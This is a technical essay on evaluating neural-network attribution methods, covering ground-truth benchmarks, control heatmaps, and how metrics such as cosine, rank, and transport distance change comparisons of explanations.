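Zhou, Booth and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews, in which only the articles "a" and "the" predicted the label. The network was more than 97% accurate, but the articles received 8.6% of its attention weights, which some researchers use as attributions. Articles made up 7.9% of the words, so this was barely better than chance.

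A feature that predicts the label perfectly is not enough to establish such a ground truth, because the network may use other features. Zhou, Booth and colleagues examined an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds whose backgrounds matched their labels, which assumed that correct attributions would fall only on the background. A network trained on it was also accurate when given only the animals, so it did not have to rely on the background. The researchers' own procedure avoids this problem by making the original content uninformative. They recommend training a network that must use a known feature and checking that the attribution method finds it before studying a real model. The result may not carry over if the real model relies on a very different kind of feature.

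*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses questions about computer-generated scenes in which the position of every object is known. One of its measures, relevance rank accuracy, is the fraction of the K highest-ranked pixels that fall inside the target region, where K is the number of pixels in that region. The table gives average scores for correctly answered questions.

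| Method | All questions | Target region over 1,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation's lead over Guided Grad-CAM shrinks from 20 points to 5 when the target regions are large. A ranking of methods can therefore depend substantially on how large the benchmark's objects are.

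The ground truth here is less reliable than in the watermark tests, because a network can answer correctly without relying only on the object in question. The benchmark partly addresses this by also reporting results for answers given with extremely high confidence, and by offering a second ground truth that includes every object in the scene. That second ground truth would suit MALeViC, where the red shape's label depends on the sizes of the other shapes.

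### Heatmaps made without the model

A uniform heatmap is a weak baseline for photographs. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a blob in the centre of every picture will often overlap the object. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares attribution methods with three control heatmaps made without the model: random noise, a blob in the centre, and a map of the picture's edges.

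Their model judges whether a photograph in an online marketplace review is AI-generated. They tested the heatmaps on 200 real photographs in which an image generator had changed one region, and took as the target the region the generator was asked to change. They also ran a causal test, which blurs the highlighted parts step by step and measures how far the model's score drops on average. The last column gives this drop minus the drop for the random heatmap.

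| Heatmap | Uses the model | Pointing game | Relevance mass accuracy | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | yes | 60.5% | 28.7% | +0.176 |
| Attention rollout | yes | 42.0% | 19.5% | +0.159 |
| Edges | no | 65.0% | 25.2% | +0.015 |
| Centre | no | 56.0% | 21.6% | +0.037 |
| Random | no | 7.5% | 16.8% | 0 |

Occlusion covers one part of the picture at a time and records the change in the output. Attention rollout combines the attention weights from all the network's layers. Both clearly beat the random heatmap in the causal test. The edge and centre heatmaps did not clearly beat it, since the 95% intervals around their advantages include zero.

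The edge map scored 65% in the pointing game, beating every method that produced a usable heatmap for all 200 pictures. Anyone who saw only that score might have concluded that the edge map explained the model well. Attention rollout did worse than both the edge and centre maps on the two box measures, although blurring the regions it highlighted affected the model much more than blurring theirs.

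The random heatmap's relevance mass accuracy of 16.8% is also an estimate of the average area of the target regions. Given that area, occlusion's 28.7% means pixels in the changed region got about twice as much attribution as other pixels. The random map's 7.5% in the pointing game is oddly low, because a random pixel should land in the target about 17% of the time.

The size of the target also affected which heatmap did best. Kuturin and colleagues compared the centre map with their own method by average precision, which measures how well a heatmap ranks changed pixels above unchanged ones. For 58 pictures with small edits, their method scored 0.336 and the centre map 0.290. For the 8 pictures with the largest edits, the centre map scored 0.925 and their method 0.743. Eight pictures are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is plausible because a very large edit almost has to include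 the centre.

These results have two weaknesses. The target regions are imprecise, because generators also change pixels outside the requested region. For one generator, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside it, so a heatmap that correctly highlighted those changes would score lower. The causal test also depends on how one removes a region. With an earlier version of the model, replacing regions with an average colour instead of blurring them reversed the sign of the advantage for a whole family of methods.

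Kuturin and colleagues accept a method only if it beats the best control by more than the statistical uncertainty. The same rule would strengthen tests of hypotheses about explanations. In the road example, it would mean comparing the crossing's share of the attribution with the shares it gets from uniform, centre and edge heatmaps of the same pictures. If the crossing's share beat these controls, its size, position or sharp outlines alone would not explain the result, though the attribution might still not be faithful to the model.

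### Box scores and usefulness to people

Box scores would be useful in practice, even without a known ground truth, if heatmaps that fit the box better helped people more. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*. They showed 320 lay participants photographs with a classifier's predicted label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the pixels that best preserve the prediction.

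One study correlated participants' accuracy with three heatmap scores on 150 correctly classified images from each of two datasets: the pointing game, intersection over union, and weakly supervised localisation. Weakly supervised localisation draws a box around the highlighted pixels and counts the heatmap as correct if the box's intersection over union with the human-drawn box is above 0.5.

| Heatmaps | Pointing game | Intersection over union | Weakly supervised localisation |
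|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| All other combinations | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.07 |

Even the highest correlation, 0.22, accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. However, some combinations of image and heatmap had only two participants, so the accuracy for a single image is a noisy estimate. Noise pulls correlations towards zero, so the true relationship could be somewhat stronger than the measured one.

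The study also included a control heatmap, made by a program that outlines the most conspicuous object in a picture without using the classifier. Across ordinary ImageNet pictures and ones altered to fool the classifier, participants were 72.1% accurate with this control, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 73.9% with Extremal Perturbation. The differences between these three were not statistically significant. Participants who saw three similar training pictures instead of a heatmap did best, at 76.1%.

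So the heatmaps that described the classifier were not measurably more useful for this task than outlines of the main object. The result may not extend to SHAP or Integrated Gradients, which Nguyen and colleagues dropped after a pilot study because those methods' heatmaps were too noisy to help participants. It also covers only whether people can spot a wrong label. A heatmap that doesn't help with that could still be accurate enough to test whether a model relies on a zebra crossing.

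## What a distance between attributions would have to satisfy

The share of attribution inside a box reduces a heatmap to one number, which suits hypotheses about how much attribution an object gets. Other questions, such as whether two patients have a high predicted risk for the same reasons, require a distance between whole attributions. The requirements for such a distance depend on whether the attributions come from different methods, models or inputs.

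### Three comparisons

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, sort comparisons by whether the model, the input and the attribution method stay the same. Some comparisons apply two methods, such as SHAP and plain gradients, to one model and one input. Others apply one method to two models, such as two networks trained on the same data from different random starting values. Müller and colleagues always keep the input fixed, but testing a hypothesis about explanations requires comparing attributions from one method and one model on two inputs.

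| What differs | Do the entries refer to the same features? | Are the values in the same unit? |
|---|---|---|
| Method | yes | often not |
| Model | yes | yes, if both outputs are on the same scale |
| Input | yes for tables, usually not for images | yes |

Müller and colleagues compare two models over a whole dataset by averaging the distance between the models' attributions over all inputs that both give the same label. Each distance is between two attributions of the same input, so the bounding box problem doesn't arise.

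The distance between two attributions for the same prediction may not be zero, because many methods rely on random sampling. Müller and colleagues repeatedly estimated SHAP values for networks that classify dry beans from 16 measurements. With 25 samples, the default in the software they used, two estimates for the same bean were on average 0.61 apart in Euclidean distance. With 125 samples they were still 0.16 apart, so a distance of 0.1 between the SHAP values of two different beans would be smaller than the noise.

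### Metrics and pseudometrics

A distance $d$ is a metric if it meets three conditions for all attributions $a$, $b$ and $c$:

- Identity: $d(a,b) = 0$ exactly when $a = b$.
- Symmetry: $d(a,b) = d(b,a)$.
- Triangle inequality: $d(a,c) \le d(a,b) + d(b,c)$.

Some measures in use fail even the symmetry condition. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes one that expresses the change in an attribution as a percentage of the original value, to make methods with different ranges comparable. Under this measure, a SHAP value changes by 100% when it goes from 10 to 20, but by only 50% when it goes from 20 to 10.

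A pseudometric relaxes the identity condition. Identical objects must still be at distance zero, but different objects may be too. *Longitudinal Distance* (2021) gives an example for data points rather than attributions. Each data point has a recorded value for every round of a network's training, and the distance between two points is the share of rounds in which their values differ. Two different points with the same record are therefore at distance zero. The triangle inequality still holds, because if two points differ in some round, any third point must differ from at least one of them in that round.

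*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) chooses its distance partly because it is a metric. Being a metric is useful, but it is a weak reason to choose a distance. The rule "0 if two attributions are identical, 1 otherwise" is also a metric, and it puts two nearly identical SHAP estimates as far apart as two opposite ones.

### What to ignore and what to notice

When people compare attributions, they often want the distance not to depend on the overall scale, the position of the object or the resolution of the picture. They may also want it to depend on the signs of the values, their order or their magnitude. Whether each requirement is reasonable depends on the comparison.

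A common way to ignore scale is the cosine distance,

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which depends only on the angle between two attributions. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) uses it so that differences in overall scaling don't count as differences in explanation. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) reports a similar argument, that the relative importance of features matters more than their absolute values.

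But the cosine distance between the stroke patient's attribution, (11, 8), and another patient's, (0.11, 0.08), is zero, even though the first patient's predicted risk is 19 points above the average and the second's is 0.19 points above. That difference matters to a clinician deciding whom to treat.

A distance that ignores scale is also unreliable for small attributions. An estimation error of length $T < L$ can turn an attribution of length $L$ by up to $\arcsin(T/L)$. The attribution (11, 8) has a length of 13.6, so an error of length 1.36 turns it by less than 6 degrees. The same error can turn an attribution of length 1.4 by about 76 degrees.

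The position of the highlighted region is irrelevant when comparing heatmaps for two photographs that show a zebra crossing in different places. But it may be the main concern when comparing heatmaps for a medical scan and an imperceptibly altered copy. Subhash and colleagues discuss attacks that use such alterations, which could move the highlighting away from a tumour without changing the predicted label.

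A clinician can tell from the sign of a value whether blood pressure raised or lowered the predicted risk. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) removes signs by converting attributions to percentages of total importance, and then compares the order of the features. Two attributions with the same order are at distance zero even if their percentages differ. This distance is appropriate for comparing which features matter most, but not whether they raise or lower the output.

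### The conflict with the axioms

Suppose a distance should ignore some change $T$, such as doubling every value. Replacing $a$ by $Ta$ must then make no difference to any distance, so

$$d(a, Ta) = d(a, a) = 0.$$

Since $a$ and $Ta$ are different attributions, the identity condition fails, so $d$ cannot be a metric on attributions. The same argument applies to moving the highlighted region within a heatmap.

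The conflict arises only if the change may affect one attribution and not the other. Switching from fractions to percentages multiplies both by 100, and a distance can stay the same under this change and still be positive for different attributions. For example, the Euclidean distance divided by the sum of the two attributions' lengths does this. Moving the highlighting in both heatmaps by the same number of pixels also leaves their Euclidean distance unchanged. But if a crossing is on the left in one photograph and on the right in another, the distance has to stay the same when the highlighting moves in only one of the heatmaps.

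Treating all attributions at distance zero from each other as a single object restores the identity condition. For example, (11, 8), (22, 16) and (0.11, 0.08) become one direction, and the angle between directions is a metric. This works for every pseudometric because, by the triangle inequality, two attributions at distance zero from each other are equally far from any other attribution, so either can represent the merged object.

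Someone has to decide which attributions to merge before using the construction, which does not determine this. A clinician who wants to know the main risk factor needs a different choice from one who wants to know how high the risk is.

Merging also cannot make a distance ignore only small differences. Suppose a pseudometric assigned distance zero to any two SHAP values less than 0.1 apart. Then 0 and 0.09 would be at distance zero, as would 0.09 and 0.18. By the triangle inequality, so would 0 and 0.18, and repeating such steps would put any two values at distance zero. Tolerating sampling noise or slight shifts in position therefore requires small positive distances and a threshold such as $\epsilon$.

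### Four features under three measures

The table compares the attribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0) with three others. One swaps the first two values, one doubles every value, and one flips the sign of the third value. The rank correlation is Spearman's, which is 1 if two attributions put the features in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

| Attribution | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance | Rank correlation |
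|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped: (0.3, 0.6, 0.1, 0) | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| Doubled: (1.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0) | 0.68 | 0 | 1 |
| Flipped: (0.6, 0.3, −0.1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.8 |

The flipped attribution is the nearest by Euclidean distance and the doubled one is the farthest, but the doubled one is the nearest by cosine distance and rank correlation. Rank correlation also doesn't distinguish the swapped attribution from the flipped one, because each reverses the order of one pair of neighbouring features (in the flipped attribution, the third feature falls below the fourth). Ranking the features by absolute value instead would give the flipped attribution a correlation of 1, tying it with the doubled one.

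A change of scale doesn't always produce a larger Euclidean distance than a change of sign. If we multiplied the values by 1.1 instead of 2, the rescaled attribution would be only 0.07 away and the nearest by all three measures.

The choice of distance also affects what counts as the centre of a group of attributions. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) combines the results of several attribution methods by looking for the attribution closest to all of them. Minimising the sum of squared Euclidean distances gives the mean for each feature, while minimising the sum of absolute differences gives the median. If three methods give a feature the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the mean is 0.4 and the median is 0.2. With a distance between rankings, finding the centre becomes a voting problem in which each method's ranking is a ballot.

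### One unit of attribution at different resolutions

Suppose two heatmaps each spread one unit of attribution evenly over $n$ pixels, in regions that don't overlap. Each highlighted pixel has a value of $1/n$, and the heatmaps differ by that amount at $2n$ pixels. Their Euclidean distance and the sum of their absolute differences are

$$\sqrt{2n \cdot \frac{1}{n^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad 2n \cdot \frac{1}{n} = 2.$$

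| Pixels per region | Euclidean distance | Sum of absolute differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 2 |

Doubling the resolution in both directions quadruples $n$ and halves the Euclidean distance, even though the regions and their attributions stay the same. With a threshold $\epsilon$ of 0.05, two heatmaps with no highlighted pixel in common count as similar once each region has at least 800 pixels. Diffuse heatmaps are also closer together than concentrated ones at the same resolution, because they spread their attribution over more pixels.

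Multiplying the Euclidean distance by the square root of the total number of pixels corrects for resolution. If each region covers 10% of the picture, the corrected distance is 4.5 at any resolution. This correction assumes that splitting a pixel also splits its attribution, as happens when the attributions must sum to a fixed total. But Grad-CAM computes a coarse heatmap and enlarges it, so each new pixel keeps roughly the value of the old one. Doubling the picture's width and height in pixels then doubles the Euclidean distance and quadruples the sum of absolute differences, so the right correction would be to average over pixels.

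Neither distance depends on how far apart the two regions are.

### Cosine distance and the triangle inequality

Suppose a model's attribution for one patient is entirely on blood pressure, (1, 0). For a second patient it is split equally between blood pressure and smoking, (1, 1), and for a third it is entirely on smoking, (0, 1). These attributions lie at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees from the blood pressure axis.

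| Pair | Angle | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| First and second patient | 45° | 0.29 |
| Second and third patient | 45° | 0.29 |
| First and third patient | 90° | 1 |

The distances through the second patient add up to 0.59, less than the direct distance of 1, so the triangle inequality fails. Cosine distance is therefore not even a pseudometric. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* traces this to the fact that cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance for attributions scaled to length 1. Squaring makes large distances disproportionately larger. On a ruler, the points 0, 1 and 2 have squared distances of 1 between neighbours but 4 between the ends.

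Squared distances between rankings have the same problem. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* describes a weighted form of Spearman's squared rank distance as a metric, but the unweighted form is not one. The squared distance is 2 between (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2), and 2 between (1, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 1), but 6 between (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 1), which violates the triangle inequality.

The cosine distance's violation of the triangle inequality doesn't affect the semantic-match AUC, which depends only on the order of the distances from the reference explanation. The angle obeys the triangle inequality and always gives the same order as the cosine distance, so it gives the same AUC. The violation does matter if one wants to infer that explanations near the reference are also near each other. With a metric, two explanations within $\epsilon$ of the reference are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. With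 the cosine distance, the first and third patients in the example are both 0.29 from the second but more than three times that distance from each other. Using the angle, or the square root of the cosine distance, restores the $2\epsilon$ bound.

### The argument that no metric is natural

Cinà and colleagues say only that it may not be straightforward to define a relevant distance. A stronger claim is that no metric is natural, meaning that none follows from the attributions alone. One can argue for it as follows:

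1. Attributions from different methods have no common unit.
2. Attributions for different inputs have no fixed matching of parts.
3. Which differences are relevant depends on the question.
4. A metric has to settle all three matters, so any choice of metric adds something that the attributions do not contain.

**Units.** A gradient measures the change in the output per unit of a feature, such as 0.3 points of risk per millimetre of mercury, while a SHAP value is in points of risk, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. Bhatt and colleagues scale all attributions to length 1 before combining them, but the scaled gradients still depend on the units of the features. Suppose the gradient is 0.3 for blood pressure and 0.5 for each year of age. If the hospital starts recording pressure in kilopascals, the gradient for blood pressure becomes 2.25, which is larger than the one for age,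 although the model's predictions don't change.

The best objection is that many methods share a unit. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both divide the output minus a baseline among the features. If they use the same baseline, their values are in points of risk and add up to the same total. The distance between them then measures how differently they divide that total. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's difference from the baseline also gives values in points of risk.

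The objection holds for these methods, though methods that share a unit may still measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method defines importance through its own assumptions. For example, one can compute SHAP values by replacing absent features with values from other patients, or by averaging over patients who share the known features. The two approaches generally agree only if the features are independent. In any case, the premise about units doesn't matter when one tests a hypothesis about one model with one method.

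**Matching.** The premise that features do not match across inputs is false for tables, because every row has the same columns. For images, it holds only when nobody has aligned or annotated them, and researchers can align some kinds, such as faces and brain scans.

The resolution problem also arises in tables with fixed columns, because the way someone divided the data into columns can affect the distance. Suppose smoking has a SHAP value of 8 for one patient and 0 for another, and their other SHAP values are equal. The Euclidean distance between them is 8. If the table contains a second, identical smoking column and the model uses both equally, each column gets a value of 4 for the first patient. The Euclidean distance then falls to 5.7, while the sum of absolute differences is still 8.

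**Relevance.** *Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport* (2024) says that the choice of a distance between explanations should depend on the application and is an open area of research. The paper proposes a measure of how widely a method's explanations vary, and lets users supply their own distance. Testing a hypothesis about blood pressure and searching for patients with similar explanations may require different distances, even with the same model, method and table.

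One could argue that a good default need not suit every question, and that Euclidean distance is adequate for SHAP values on tables. The attributions cover the same columns, and every value is in the units of the output, so no feature needs rescaling before one adds up the differences. If a hypothesis concerns only some columns, one can compute the distance over those alone, as Cinà and colleagues did in their synthetic experiment.

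The strongest objection to the argument is that SHAP values share a unit, but a common unit doesn't determine how to combine differences across features. If one patient's values differ from the reference by 6 points in one feature, and another's differ by 3 points in each of four features, which patient is farther from the reference depends on how the differences are combined.

| Differences from the reference | Euclidean distance | Sum of absolute differences | Largest difference |
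|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0, 0, 0) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (3, 3, 3, 3) | 6 | 12 | 3 |

The two patients are equally far from the reference by Euclidean distance. The first is nearer by the sum of absolute differences, and the second is nearer by the largest absolute difference. All three measures are metrics and are expressed in points of risk.

How much this matters depends on the number of features. For $m$ features, the sum of absolute differences is at least the Euclidean distance and at most $\sqrt{m}$ times as large. With 12 columns, that factor is about 3.5, so if one patient's attribution is more than 3.5 times as far from the reference as another's by Euclidean distance, it is also farther by the sum. Euclidean distance is therefore a reasonable default for finding attributions that are clearly far from the reference in a small table, although the order of closer ones may depend on the metric.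 For a heatmap with 50,000 pixels, the factor is about 224, so even a large difference in Euclidean distance may disappear or reverse under another metric.

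## Agreement measures in use and how they differ

Most agreement measures in use come from studies of whether different attribution methods explain one prediction in the same way. The methods' values often have no common unit, so these measures tend to drop the values and keep only the order or signs of the features. Dropping the values can lose information for no benefit when someone tests a hypothesis with a single method.

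### Top features, ranks and signs

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* about what they regard as a disagreement between two explanations. Of these, 21 rely on the set of top features, usually the first five to ten, 19 look at the signs of those features, 18 at their order, and 16 at the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision. But 24 said they cannot directly compare the values from different methods.

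Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. If $T_k(a)$ is the set of the $k$ features with the largest absolute values in attribution $a$, feature agreement is

$$\mathrm{FA}(a,b) = \frac{|T_k(a) \cap T_k(b)|}{k}.$$

Three stricter measures count a shared feature only if it also has the same sign in both attributions (sign agreement), the same position (rank agreement), or both (signed rank agreement). The other two, pairwise rank agreement and rank correlation, apply to any set of features the user chooses. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both attributions put in the same order, and rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient.

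Suppose two methods explain one patient's stroke risk as follows.

| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 8 | 10 |
| Smoking | 6 | −6 |
| Age | −4 | −2 |
| Cholesterol | 2 | 4 |
| Weight | 1 | 1 |

With $k = 4$, the measures range from 25% to 100%:

| Measure | What matches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | all four top features | 100% |
| Sign agreement | blood pressure, age, cholesterol | 75% |
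| Rank agreement | blood pressure, smoking | 50% |
| Signed rank agreement | blood pressure | 25% |
| Pairwise rank agreement, all features | 9 of 10 pairs | 90% |
| Rank correlation, absolute values | | 0.9 |
| Rank correlation, signed values | | 0.4 |

These measures use only the order and signs of the values, so a tiny change in a value near the top-$k$ cutoff can have a large effect. If cholesterol had a value of 1.01 in method A, lowering it by 0.02 would push it out of the top four. Rank agreement is also sensitive to insertions. If one method's top four features are A, B, C, D in order and another's are E, A, B, C, they share three features, but their rank agreement is zero.

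For a local hypothesis, one can compute pairwise rank agreement and rank correlation on only the features the hypothesis concerns. This doesn't work for the top-$k$ measures, because the attributions determine which features are compared, and those might not include a feature the hypothesis concerns, such as blood pressure.

### How much agreement arises by chance

Two attributions that rank $d$ features at random, with random signs, still agree to some extent. The table gives the expected scores for COMPAS (records of criminal defendants) and AG News (sentences from news articles), two of the datasets that Krishna and colleagues used.

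| Measure | Expected by chance | COMPAS, top 5 of 7 features | AG News, top 11 of about 44 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | $k/d$ | 71% | 25% |
| Sign agreement | $k/2d$ | 36% | 13% |
| Rank agreement | $1/d$ | 14% | 2% |
| Signed rank agreement | $1/2d$ | 7% | 1% |
| Pairwise rank agreement | $1/2$ | 50% | 50% |

On COMPAS, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures. Those two also have the highest chance levels. Feature agreement cannot fall below 60% on this dataset, because any two sets of five features out of its seven share at least three.

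On AG News, rank agreement was below 10% for most pairs of methods, which Krishna and colleagues interpret as disagreement on over 90% of the top features. This overstates the problem, because rank agreement counts a word as a mismatch even if it is third in one attribution and fourth in the other. They also suggest that disagreement may worsen as the number of features grows. The measure itself causes part of this effect, since the rank agreement of two unrelated attributions over $d$ features averages $1/d$, which falls as features are added.

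Rescaling a score so that chance becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1 makes scores easier to compare across datasets. On AG News, the feature agreement between plain gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the input value, was 0.61. With a chance level of 0.25, the rescaled score is (0.61 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.48.

LIME fits a simple linear model around the input, and KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values by sampling. For photographs, the rank correlation between them was 0.90. It was only 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input. Krishna and colleagues suggest that granularity may explain the difference, because LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of a photograph and the other two scored single pixels. But the two pairs also used different methods, so either could explain the result.

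### Correlation with and without the values

Spearman's correlation uses the ranks of the features, while Pearson's uses the attribution values themselves. The attributions (10, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and (10, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) have a Pearson correlation of 0.999, because the first feature dominates both. Their Spearman correlation is only 0.2, because it gives the order of the three tiny values as much weight as the position of the large one. When many features have attributions near zero, most of the ranking may be noise.

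*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) shows a pair of attributions with a Pearson correlation of −0.83 but a Spearman correlation of 1.00. The Spearman correlation ignores signs here because the paper ranks features by absolute value. A Spearman correlation is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper reporting it states whether it used absolute values.

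### A randomisation test with two verdicts

The choice of agreement measure can change the result of a well-known test of attribution methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step, they compared the new heatmap with the original. If a heatmap stays the same when the learned weights are gone, it cannot be used to explain what the network has learned.

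"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measured the similarity between heatmaps before and after randomizing a network's weights in four ways: Spearman's correlation of the absolute values, Spearman's correlation of the signed values, the structural similarity index, and the correlation between histograms of gradients. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as the weights became random, while Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, did not. For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on the measure. The signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the other three measures stayed high, and the bird in the input image was still visible in the heatmap.

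Four pixels are enough to show how this can happen with gradient × input:

| Brightness | Gradient, trained | Gradient, random | Attribution, trained | Attribution, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.6 | 1 | −1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The rank correlation is 1 for absolute values and 0.2 for signed values. Bright pixels get large attributions from either network, and only the signs depend on the weights. Real random gradients also vary in size, which lowers the correlation for absolute values, but the picture's brightness still affects both heatmaps.

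The structural similarity index stayed high even though Adebayo and colleagues did not take absolute values for it. For each small window of two heatmaps $a$ and $b$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma^2$ a variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ small constants. The overall score is the average over all windows. In a window where both heatmaps are zero, the formula gives exactly 1. If 80% of the windows are empty in both heatmaps and the rest score 0, the overall similarity is 0.8. This may account for some of the high scores.

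A histogram of gradients counts the directions of the edges in each part of an image. These gradients are changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, not gradients of the model. The usual version treats a change from dark to light the same as one from light to dark, so reversing every sign in a heatmap leaves its histogram unchanged.

The drop in the signed correlation is enough to show that Integrated Gradients depends on the learned weights. The high absolute correlation shows that the places it highlights depend heavily on the picture. Cinà and colleagues compute the share of attribution inside a box from absolute values, so a bright zebra crossing could get a large share even from an untrained network. One could check this by randomising the road model's weights and recomputing the crossing's share. If it barely changed, the original share would be poor evidence that the model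 had learned to use crossings.

### Heatmaps as distributions

If a heatmap has no negative values, dividing it by its total turns it into a distribution over pixels. Researchers who predict where people look in a picture have many measures for comparing such distributions. In *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability*, Amorim, Abreu and colleagues (2023) used ten of these measures to compare heatmaps from eight attribution methods with those of ProtoPNet, a network that classifies images by their similarity to learned examples. The task was to detect the spread of breast cancer in images of lymph-node tissue.

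One borrowed measure, called similarity, adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel. It equals 1 minus half the sum of absolute differences, so it contains the same information as that sum. Another, the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(a \,\Vert\, b) = \sum_p a_p \log \frac{a_p}{b_p},$$

is not symmetric, and it is infinite if $b$ is zero at any pixel where $a$ is not. Software usually avoids this by adding a small constant to every pixel, which then affects the result.

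Amorim and colleagues found that SmoothGrad and occlusion overlapped most with ProtoPNet's heatmaps, which they treat as the ground truth. But the attribution methods explained separately trained networks. If those networks relied on different tissue than ProtoPNet did, a faithful heatmap would score low on all ten measures.

### Transport distance

All of the measures so far compare heatmaps at matching positions, although structural similarity and histograms of gradients allow some movement within a window. Transport distance, also called Wasserstein distance, takes into account how far apart the positions are. It is the least total work needed to turn one heatmap into the other by moving attribution between pixels:

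$$W(a,b) = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{p,q} \gamma_{pq}\, D(p,q).$$

Here $\gamma_{pq}$ is the amount moved from pixel $p$ to pixel $q$, and $D(p,q)$ is the distance between them. The minimum is over all ways of moving attribution that turn $a$ into $b$.

Consider a heatmap on a four-by-four grid with one unit of attribution in the top left cell. The table compares it with four others.

| Position of the unit in the other heatmap | Euclidean distance | Transport distance |
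|---|---|---|
| One cell to the right | 1.41 | 1 |
| Three cells to the right | 1.41 | 3 |
| Opposite corner | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| Half in the top left, half three cells to the right | 0.71 | 1.5 |

Euclidean distance is the same for every complete move, while transport distance grows with the displacement. Transport distance is therefore useful when position matters but small shifts don't, for example when comparing heatmaps for roughly aligned brain scans, or for one scan before and after a slight alteration. It also depends much less on resolution than Euclidean distance does, if $D$ is a fraction of the picture's width.

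This measure is unsuitable for a hypothesis about zebra crossings, however, because the measured similarity falls as the crossing gets farther from its position in the reference picture, even if all the attribution is on the crossing in both pictures.

The definition assumes amounts that one can move, so negative values need special treatment. For example, a row of four pixels might have attributions (+1, −1, 0, 0) in one heatmap and (−1, +1, 0, 0) in another.

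| Treatment of signs | Transport distance |
|---|---|
| Take absolute values | 0 |
| Keep only positive values | 1 |
| Move positive and negative values separately and add the costs | 2 |

With absolute values, two opposite explanations are identical. Moving the two signs separately avoids this, but requires both heatmaps to have the same positive total and the same negative total. SHAP heatmaps rarely do. Another option is to compute

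$$W(a^+ + b^-,\; b^+ + a^-),$$

where $a^+$ contains the positive values of $a$ and $a^-$ the sizes of its negative ones. This requires only that the signed totals be equal, so for SHAP values the two pictures must have the same output minus baseline. But it also lets neighbouring positive and negative values nearly cancel. That is welcome if they are sampling noise, but not if they are evidence for and against the label from adjacent parts of an object. Rescaling unequal totals discards how strong the evidence was, and it is impossible when a total is zero.

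*AttributionScanner* (Xuan, Ono and colleagues, 2024) is a tool that groups pictures so that a user can find out what an image classifier relies on. It avoids the problem of negative values by using Grad-CAM, which normally discards them. To check that neighbouring pictures had similar explanations, Xuan, Ono and colleagues averaged the Wasserstein similarity between the heatmaps of each picture's ten nearest neighbours. This check is reasonable for the portraits they studied, because hair and mouths are in roughly the same places. It is less reliable for photographs of birds, where two heatmaps can highlight the same place even though one photograph shows a bird there and the other shows water.

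The grouping itself does not use transport distance. The classifier's last convolutional layer describes each part $(i,j)$ of a picture with a feature vector $F_{ij}$, and Xuan and colleagues average these vectors using the attributions $W_{ij}$ as weights:

$$F_W = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij} F_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{i,j} W_{ij} = 1.$$

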